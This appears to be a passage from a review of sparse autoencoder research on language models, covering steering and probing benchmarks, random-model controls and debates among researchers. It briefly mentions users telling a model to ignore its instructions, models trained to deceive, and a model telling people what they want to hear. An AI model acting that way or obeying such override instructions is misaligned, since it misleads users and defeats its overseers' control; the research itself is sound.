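In January 2025, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with a dozen other methods on a much larger set of concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two instruction-tuned models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were automatically generated labels of Gemma Scope latents, such as "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", so each came with an SAE latent that supposedly represented it.

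The other methods needed examples, which cost less than a cent per concept to make:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 72 instructions and worked the concept into each answer.
2. The Gemma model answered 72 other instructions in its normal way.
3. For the detection test only, GPT-4o-mini also wrote harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. For the mathematical "root", that could be the root of a tree.

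For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to bring up the concept even where it seemed out of place. The fine-tuning baselines trained Gemma on the 72 positive examples, either by adjusting all its weights or by training small additions to the weights (LoRA) or to the activations (LoReFT). Several other methods, such as linear probes, used the examples to find a single direction. The simplest of these, difference of means, took the difference between the average activations on positive and negative examples. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for detection and steering together.

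The SAE method steered the model by adding the latent's decoder direction to the activation. A second version, SAE-A, did not use the latents' labels. It used the latent that best detected the concept in the training examples.

Each steered model answered 10 everyday instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five to measure the result. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept (C), whether it was related to the instruction (I), and whether it was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

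steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, as does a page that only repeats the word "bridge". An answer that is barely adequate in all three respects scores 1.

The score thus rewards inserting a topic into an answer without ruining the answer, which is a rather narrow kind of control. The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is relevant to the instruction, so a steered model that gets its facts wrong can still receive full marks.

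### What AxBench found

The detection scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). Both columns are averages over the four places, except for full fine-tuning, which covers only Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
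| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

SAE steering mostly failed. Any score above zero is at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5 percent of the answers were minimally acceptable in all three respects. For prompting, that share must be at least 44.7 percent, since no answer can score above 2. Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5 percent of concepts, counting ties as half. Difference of means, the simplest method, had a real but modest advantage over the SAE, beating it on 58.7 percent of concepts, but both performed poorly.

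The SAE's detection score may have been low at first because the original latents were badly labeled. Choosing the latent using examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so differences in wording may have helped this classifier.

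Methods that were better at detecting concepts weren't necessarily better at steering. SAE-A detected concepts far better than the labeled latents but steered slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Evidently, a direction can track a concept in the input but do little to produce it in the output.

Wu and colleagues blame the SAE's results partly on the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A low AxBench score therefore reflects both the latent and its label. Suppose a latent reliably makes a model write about baseball, but its label is "references to scheduled events". AxBench will give it a low score for steering, even though it works well for steering toward baseball. The competing methods avoid this problem because they learn from examples of the concept as the label describes it.

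### Did AxBench use the wrong latents?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that many latents are unsuitable for steering because they only detect patterns in the input. For example, one latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires strongly on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly doesn't make the model use the word in a story, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a latent in layer 22 can steer the model's output. Its direction promotes the word "hair", and at the right strength the model writes about a girl in a crowd whose "hair was a mess".

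They proposed an *output score* to find latents of the second kind:

1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to get the 20 tokens it most favors.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up strongly.
3. Check how likely the best-placed of those 20 tokens has become as the next word.

Latents that score well are mostly in later layers, and few latents are good at both detecting and producing a word. The test needs one run of the model per latent and no labeled examples, so the method as a whole remains unsupervised. These are the steering scores on AxBench for Gemma-2-9B:

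| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe, which brings SAEs close to LoRA, came from rerunning the test. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any selection, and selection added only another 0.083. They suggest that their rerun may have used different instructions, or that the judge's ratings are unstable. They didn't rerun LoRA or the other methods, so nobody knows whether those scores would have risen too.

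Selecting latents also seems to remove concepts from the average, because AxBench assigns one latent to each concept. The other methods' averages still cover all 500 concepts. The higher score doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward one of the dropped concepts. Still, the large improvement at layer 20, from 0.293 to 0.546, supports the narrower claim that one can predict which latents will steer well.

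Automated label scores are much less useful for this. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for three language models and compared each SAE's label score with its steering score on a smaller version of AxBench. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the two scores put a pair of SAEs in the same order about 65 percent of the time. They also tried choosing latents by how much turning them up changes the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 when latents were chosen by output score. However, they kept whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the group after seeing the results.

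Several groups have since looked for better rules for choosing latents and steering strengths. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior is not the best strategy, and that latents with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the necessary strength from the SAE's weights alone. Latents in a crowded part of the dictionary behaved differently from isolated ones, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55, but this relationship weakened in deep layers.

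### Relabeling latents with human tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* replaced the automated labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent gets the label "baseball" if it fires on a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in other posts. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, discarded latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches on each forum.

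They then steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B at 20 strengths, chose the best strength for each latent, and tested it on held-out instructions. They present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues report also choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the tuning is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

On several forums, the relabeled latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better. The SAE nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must have come from answers that were less fluent or strayed from the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and doubt that it is a good way to control a model in production.

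The comparison with LoRA gives the SAE an advantage because the two were scored on different concepts. LoRA's score comes from AxBench and covers the benchmark's original, often convoluted concepts, while the SAE was scored on simple ones like "baseball". Prompting scored higher on the simple concepts than on the original ones, and LoRA might have too. The SAE method also worked poorly for steering another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

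But the judge sometimes scored the SAE too low. When the SAE was used to steer the model toward "Spain", the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it zero for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favored one method over another.

The experiment used labels to choose latents, but the SAE learned its directions without them, so the result is good evidence that its dictionary contains some directions that control concepts people can name. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so these latents had largely been chosen for what they detect. In AxBench, choosing latents that way hadn't improved steering at all. One likely reason for the difference is that SAE-A had to supply a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and ignore tags that had no match.

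That freedom makes the result less relevant to someone who has a particular concept in mind. They would also need labeled examples to find the latent, and could use the same examples to compute a difference of means or train a direction for steering. A fair comparison would give those methods the same tags and let them keep their 50 best too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run one. Neither AxBench nor the relabeling experiment tests whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody thought to label, because both start from a list of named concepts.

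### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting "can seem unfair", since developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection has some force if the aim is to learn about a model's internals. Prompting involves no hypothesis about how the model represents baseball, so its success isn't evidence against a latent that is supposed to represent it. But AxBench presents steering as a possible alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, so it would be odd to leave out prompting, the method most people would try first.

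Prompting also becomes harder to beat as models improve. In AxBench, its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to almost 1.1 on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE's score hardly changed. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), prompting scored 1.49 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.55 on Gemma-3-27B, though with fewer concepts and longer answers.

The same study suggests that steering with a single direction can come much closer to prompting than SAEs do. Its new method trains a direction on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, so that adding the direction to the activation makes the first kind of answer more likely and removing it makes the second kind more likely. On Gemma-2-9B, this method scored 0.89 at layer 20, against 1.08 for prompting, and on Gemma-3-27B it scored 1.27. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, it beat prompting by 0.76 to 0.70. So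 a general limit on steering with one direction can't explain the SAE's low scores in AxBench.

Excluding prompting from AxBench wouldn't have changed the SAE's position much, because ReFT-r1 and difference of means also beat it. Both methods add a direction to the activations, as the SAE method does.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested ways to keep concepts out of a model's answers. Prompting worked best under ordinary conditions, but trained directions held up better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. Larger models were more likely to abandon their instructions, apparently because they are better at doing what the user asks. Preventing unwanted behavior under such pressure would be a more natural test of steering than adding baseball to a recipe, but the study tested only directions trained for this purpose, not SAE latents.

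## Early 2025: detecting concepts, compared with linear probes

AxBench's detection test was so easy that a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. In early 2025, two teams with two members in common tested SAEs on harder detection problems, which they chose because an SAE seemed likely to help.

A linear probe for Gemma-2-9B has a weight for each of the roughly 3,500 numbers in an activation. Given 20 labeled texts, a huge number of weightings will separate the two groups perfectly, and most of them rely on accidents of those 20 texts. A classifier that can use only a few SAE latents has far fewer ways to fit such accidents. If one latent represents "basketball", a handful of examples should be enough to find it, a few wrong labels shouldn't prevent that, and it should still work on new kinds of text. However, an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so some information is lost.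 Both teams therefore expected ordinary probes to do better with plenty of clean data, and hoped that SAEs would do better when the data was poor or the test texts differed from the training texts.

### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question about texts. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether the second half of a passage follows from the first. The team ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the layer 20 activation at the last token. They built SAE probes much as SAEBench's sparse probing does. They selected the k Gemma Scope latents that best separated "yes" from "no" training examples, usually with k set to 16 or 128, and trained a logistic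 regression, a standard linear classifier, on them.

The baselines on raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, a nearest-neighbor method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The measure was *AUC* (also called AUROC), as in AxBench's detection test. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, and guessing gives 0.5.

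With several SAE probes and 113 datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some test sets by luck. To avoid counting luck as success, the team imagined a practitioner with a toolbox of methods. For each dataset, the practitioner trains every method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on a set of validation examples, and only then runs it on the test set. The team did this with and without SAE probes in the toolbox:

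gain = (test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available) − (test AUC of the method chosen without them)

The gain can be negative, because an SAE probe may look best on the validation examples and then do worse on the test set. With 1,024 training examples and no added difficulty, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average gain was slightly below zero. The team expected about that. They had pinned their hopes on four harder conditions:

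| Condition | Range tested | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | No advantage |
| New kinds of text | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation examples don't resemble the test examples, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other two, the practitioner did choose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but many of those choices were ties. With very few examples, several methods scored perfectly in validation, and the team's rule chose the SAE probe in a tie. The results for the first three conditions were similar on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, except on a few datasets where SAE probes did well.

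One of the altered datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail on new text. The task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One latent, labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the team translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English text, but anyone relying on it would have expected the latent to detect mentions of living rooms in other languages too.

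The team also tried to improve SAE probes by discarding latents whose labels OpenAI's o1 judged irrelevant. This raised the AUC on two of three altered datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but changing the text had lowered it by much more. The labels were a poor guide to which latents to keep. Of the eight latents in the "living room" probe, the one that did best on French text had a label about laboratory equipment, and o1 had ranked it last.

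The team compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Early wins that disappeared

These results were more negative than the team's first ones. After a two-week project on about 60 datasets, the team had reported that SAE probes helped when data was scarce and when labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) describes how promising results kept vanishing once the team worked harder on the baselines. For instance, SAE probes had the highest test scores on some very noisy datasets, but the team couldn't reliably predict from the validation scores whether the SAE probe or the baseline would be better.

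SAE probes also seemed to have an advantage when they used the whole text. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's highest value across the text, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of their datasets. These SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets, compared with 2.2 percent for SAE probes that used only the last token.

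However, the baselines still saw only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had used the highest value of each raw number in the activation, which works badly because a single number has no clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one that learns which tokens to use:

score = w₁(x₁·v) + w₂(x₂·v) + w₃(x₃·v) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations on successive tokens, and v is a learned direction used to detect the property. The weights w add up to 1, and a second learned direction determines which tokens get the most weight. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. More than half of its apparent success had come from comparing a method that uses the whole text with methods that use only one token.

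### Was the test fair to SAEs?

One commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected to using a single layer for every dataset. The team had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average, but the model might represent the answer to a particular question with one or two features at layer 12 and only indirectly at layer 20. This would hurt an SAE probe more than a baseline, because a baseline can combine hundreds of weak clues and the SAE probe is limited to k latents. A fairer toolbox would include every method at several layers. A reply accepted that the choice favored the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. The published results don't include a test of this.

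The same commenter argued more generally that even a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and one latent for each feature of the model, might lose to linear probes. A model may not represent some of the 113 properties as features at any layer. For example, it has little reason to compute whether a headline was on the front page. Other properties may combine dozens of simpler features, too many for a probe with a small k. The reply was that if SAEs faithfully describe the model's own concepts, and these aren't the concepts people need, SAEs are still less useful than many had hoped.

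### Detecting harmful requests

The second study appeared in Google DeepMind's March 2025 research update by Smith and colleagues. They tried to detect whether a user's request has harmful intent, which developers want to know. The correct answer depends on the request, not the model's reply, so a harmful request counts as harmful even if the model complies.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, including harmful requests disguised in ways that the training set didn't contain and harmless requests that looked alarming. A probe that had learned only the style of the training prompts should do badly on this test.

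A linear probe at layer 20 had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. This surprised the team, who had thought the task was hard, and left SAEs no room to outperform the probe.

Probes built on the latents fell short of the linear probe. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and a probe on about 20 was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind as the training set. But contrary to the team's prediction, it did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts, while the linear probe stayed accurate.

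The public SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than the model's own chat responses, so they might have missed features that matter in conversations. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe.

Part of the trouble was that the SAE lost information. To measure this, the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents. These are the drops in AUC compared with a probe on the original activations:

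| SAE | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the loss is too small to notice. On shifted prompts, the linear probe misranks about one pair in a thousand, while the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction misranks about one in twenty. Fine-tuning recovers only about a fifth of this loss.

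### Exposing flaws in datasets

SAEs were more useful for examining the training data. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking for a question mark. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. They point out that this made the comparison harder for SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from data that an SAE had helped to clean.

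Kantamneni and colleagues found several flaws of this kind. One dataset is for classifying texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, and a single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82. The latent fired mostly on periods and other punctuation. The AI texts usually ended with a period, and the human ones more often with a space. The latent's automated label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", didn't mention punctuation, so someone had to look at the passages on which the latent fired to find the flaw.

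Another latent helped the team find mistakes in CoLA, a widely used collection of linguists' example sentences, each labeled as grammatical or not. The latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA labeled grammatical, such as "He will can go". The team then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and a majority of the models disagreed with CoLA's label on 25 percent of them. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, native speakers had disagreed with 13 percent of the labels, so the language models may have been too strict.

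On the sentences with disputed labels, the single SAE latent agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did. Agreeing with them on such a sentence means contradicting its label, so a classifier that follows the labels less closely will tend to do better on these sentences and worse on the rest. The result therefore does not clearly show that the SAE is better, and over all sentences the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

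Simpler methods also found the flaws. The logistic regression probe for CoLA flagged many mislabeled sentences. For the ChatGPT dataset, the team ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most on punctuation. Neel Nanda, a senior author of both studies, had suggested this check, and its success surprised the team.

Kantamneni and Engels say SAEs still made the work considerably easier, because the public website Neuronpedia already lists the latents with examples. They also expect the check with an ordinary probe to miss a flaw that is only the second or third most important clue, since a probe gives one combined score rather than a list like an SAE's. Neither study measured how much time an SAE saves or how many flaws each method misses.

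### From a failed probe to "the wrong tool"

Smith and colleagues took the harmful-intent result as evidence that SAEs aren't the right tool for practical work. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. If an SAE's latents are the concepts a model uses, a few of them should be enough to express harmful intent, and a probe built on those few should carry over to new kinds of prompts.
2. The model's activations contain the necessary information, since a linear probe finds it.
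3. Probes built on a few latents did not carry over as well.
4. So either the SAE failed to learn the relevant concepts, or harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts and the linear probe pieces it together from many of them.
5. Either way, someone who wants to detect harmful intent should use the linear probe.
6. Detecting harmful intent is a fair example of what people want from interpretability, and SAEs have lost on other practical tasks too.

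The measurements in the middle of this argument are solid for one model and one task, but the team was much less sure why the SAE had failed. Its latents might be muddled versions of the right concepts, or its dictionary might lack important directions. Both would be reasons to train better SAEs. Misleading patterns in the training data might also have their own latents, in which case a probe that uses few latents would not be especially likely to pick out the real signal. Or harmful intent might be a fuzzy category that depends on who wrote the labels, though it would then be odd that a linear probe generalizes so well. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true at once.

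If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, the SAE may have described the model correctly and still have been useless for detecting harmful intent. A downstream task can't distinguish this from the SAE describing the model incorrectly. One commenter suggested testing whether the latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of whether a prompt fits a category that people defined. Failing that test would be more damaging to SAEs.

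The opening assumption, that good latents should make probes generalize better, is the weakest. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were now much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

### DeepMind's decision

The team nevertheless announced that it would lower the priority of basic SAE research. The probing result alone wouldn't have been enough for that decision, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found much the same on 113 datasets, Farrell and colleagues had found SAEs worse than a simple rival for removing knowledge, and AxBench had found them worse for steering. The successes that included a proper comparison with baselines were mostly in narrow settings. In one, an SAE stopped a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code), a concept that is probably easy for an SAE to capture. Known faults such as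 feature absorption added to the doubts.

Smith and colleagues also suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. They thought this effort had made sense mainly because SAEs might transform interpretability as a whole, which now seemed unlikely. They still expected to use SAEs to explore strange behavior and check datasets. They advised others to stop concentrating on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and to work on the faults that limit SAEs in practice. The team turned to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive and comparisons between versions of a model, and set out a broader strategy in December 2025.

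### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Samuel Marks, a coauthor of an earlier study that used SAEs to remove a bias from a classifier, argued that the probing experiments tested the wrong hypothesis, namely that classifiers generalize better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents, he wrote, a probe on a few of them might not generalize much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, that result would count against interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been no strong reason to expect it to help.

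Marks thought it would be fairer to let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. An experiment that only limits the number of latents doesn't use anyone's understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a similar approach by letting o1 discard latents, and gained little, but they used only three datasets and the labels were unreliable.

This is a good objection to the probes with few latents, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which had no such limit. If the SAE had reconstructed every activation exactly, that probe would have matched the linear probe. The drop of 0.048 therefore comes from this SAE's reconstruction error.

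Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of the whole record. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many faults, and the few successes were contrived or limited to discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he said, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have been content if SAE probes had done slightly worse than linear probes, but he took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. He also said that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. Arthur Conmy, another team member, thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the effort spent on them.

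Marks agreed that many of these were reasonable grounds for doubt, and went on to consider what people should conclude when a simple baseline does as well as an SAE. They might conclude that the SAE's earlier success was less impressive than it had looked, which weakens the case for SAEs in particular. Or they might conclude that few tasks need interpretability at all, which weakens the case for the whole field. Marks gave examples of how the balance varies:

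- Linear probes can also find misleading patterns in a dataset. A probe used in this way is arguably an interpretability method too, so this mostly moves credit from one such method to another.
- In an exercise where teams had to find out what was wrong with a model, ordinary semantic search of its training data did well. This mostly shows that the task needed less interpretability than people had thought.
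- A linear probe used only as a classifier isn't interpretability in the relevant sense, because nobody examines the direction it finds. When it beats an SAE, the result should usually lower one's opinion of interpretability as a whole.

On this account, the DeepMind team drew too narrow a conclusion, because their result should have made them more doubtful about interpretability as well as SAEs. Conmy said he had become more pessimistic about the field and had mostly moved to other work.

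They also disagreed about where interpretability could be most valuable. Marks attributed only about 35 percent of its expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and thought Nanda attributed nearly all of it to that. Marks saw more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and a model that tells them what they want to hear may give identical answers to every question that people can check. A linear probe needs labeled examples of the difference, but someone who understands the latents might tell the two models apart without any.

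Marks's own example of this was the bias study, which removed the influence of gender from a classifier of professions without data labeled by gender. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the experiment less convincing, but he thought the general argument still held. One commenter doubted that the problem would come up in practice, because people with the resources for the interpretability work could usually collect the data instead.

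### Discovering concepts nobody listed

In June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues proposed in *Position* a way to reconcile the failures of SAEs with the continuing interest in them. In probing, steering and unlearning, a researcher starts with a concept and tries to use it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as "What makes people click on a headline?"

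The main example is a method from an earlier study by Movva and others:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of many headlines.
2. Find the latents that best predict how many people clicked.
3. Have a language model label those latents, and treat each label as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and people rated the hypotheses more helpful. Other researchers have used SAEs to compare two versions of a model. They noticed, for example, that the larger of two OLMo models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

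Faulty latents are also much less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A "protest" latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to the hypothesis that such headlines get more clicks. They can then test the hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly, without the SAE, and comparing clicks. This test doesn't require ground truth about the model's internals, because the hypothesis is about headlines. For the same reason, confirming the hypothesis provides little evidence about whether the latents match the model's features.

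Peng and colleagues also discuss an example about a model's internals. Anthropic researchers studied a model that wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it" and then rhymed it with "rabbit". Using a close relative of an SAE, they found a "rabbit" unit active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme. They then confirmed this by intervening on the model, which provides most of the evidence.

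The distinction fits the results of the time well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. It also doesn't establish that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one commenter said that SAEs, like other methods for finding groups in data, are useful for a first look but have odd omissions, and do worse than a supervised method once there is a definite hypothesis. Marks largely agreed. The commenter also found it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals or expensive training beforehand. Answering that would take more comparisons like the one with headlines.

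### Later results on detection

Some later results were better for SAEs even when the concept was known in advance. In October 2025, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* described probes that detect personal information in conversations with Rakuten's AI agents. The probes were trained on synthetic data but had to work on real data, and SAE probes handled this shift much better than other probes. SAEs had done worse on this kind of shift in the DeepMind study. However, the Rakuten result covers only one task, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools.

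These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of SAE classifiers differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they keep, which classifier they train and which baseline they use. This makes it hard to tell which difference explains why the results favor SAEs in one study and not in another.

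Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, looked for the cause of the failures on new data. An activation can contain information that a linear probe can't extract, as with the two features stored in one number. They estimate that if a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method could recover them from an activation of about 920 numbers. A linear method would need about 20,000, far more than most models have. So a good enough sparse method could in principle beat a linear probe, despite the common argument that an SAE can't because its latents contain less information than the activation.

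To find out why SAEs fall short, the team made synthetic data from known features and tested SAEs on combinations of features that had never occurred together in training. The SAEs did badly. The team then replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. This procedure recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions, but still failed when given the directions the SAE had learned. The main problem was therefore the learned directions, many of which were substantially wrong.

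This supports the more hopeful of DeepMind's explanations, that SAEs fail because they learn the concepts badly. But the synthetic data was built from sparse linear features, so it can't show that harmful intent is made of such features in a real model. There is also no ready replacement for SAEs. An older method learned better directions when there were few features, but also failed when there were many. On real activations, the slower procedure with learned directions beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tried with Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it also beat probes trained on raw activations.

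## 2025–2026: trained tools compared with random ones

Suppose an SAE's latents have an average label score of 0.9. This is evidence of learning only if an SAE that had learned nothing would score much lower. Researchers test this with a *random control*, in which they replace something learned with random numbers, repeat the evaluation, and compare the scores. If the score barely changes, it isn't evidence of learning in the part they randomized. Adebayo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to saliency maps in 2018.

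To test whether an SAE's score depends on what the language model learned, researchers can randomize the model and train an SAE on it in the usual way. They can also keep the trained model and randomize part of the SAE, which tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. An SAE may correctly describe the activations of a random network, so a high score in the first experiment doesn't mean that the SAE is faulty.

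### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
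- the same, but with the trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) left in place.

In another condition, the trained model ran with a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, so "cat" had a different embedding every time it appeared. Labels should be useless in that condition.

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for labels from the trained and random versions overlapped, while the condition with changing embeddings scored near chance. The label scores differed more in small models such as Pythia-70M. Reconstruction scores such as explained variance were broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered was not a useful comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

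A random network can produce latents with good labels because it gives a token the same embedding every time. A latent can therefore fire on "cat" and nothing else, and "the word cat" is a correct label that is easy to write and test. To look for such latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

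Here each p is one token's share of the latent's total activation, so a latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, a difference that didn't show up in the usual scores.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why SAEs can reconstruct the activations of random networks so well. The first is that text may already have a sparse structure, which random networks preserve. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients with new directions. The second is that random networks may create sparse structure themselves. In toy experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer network were nearly as sparse when the inputs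 were pure noise as when they were built from sparse features. They leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

The paper's original title was "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and some readers took it as bad news for SAEs. One online discussion compared it to a well-known brain-scanning study of a dead salmon, which cast doubt on much of brain-imaging research. Several commenters blamed the evaluation methods instead. One pointed out that Anthropic researchers had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token latents and others that made little sense. Another predicted that latents from random networks would look much worse than those from trained models if people examined them properly.

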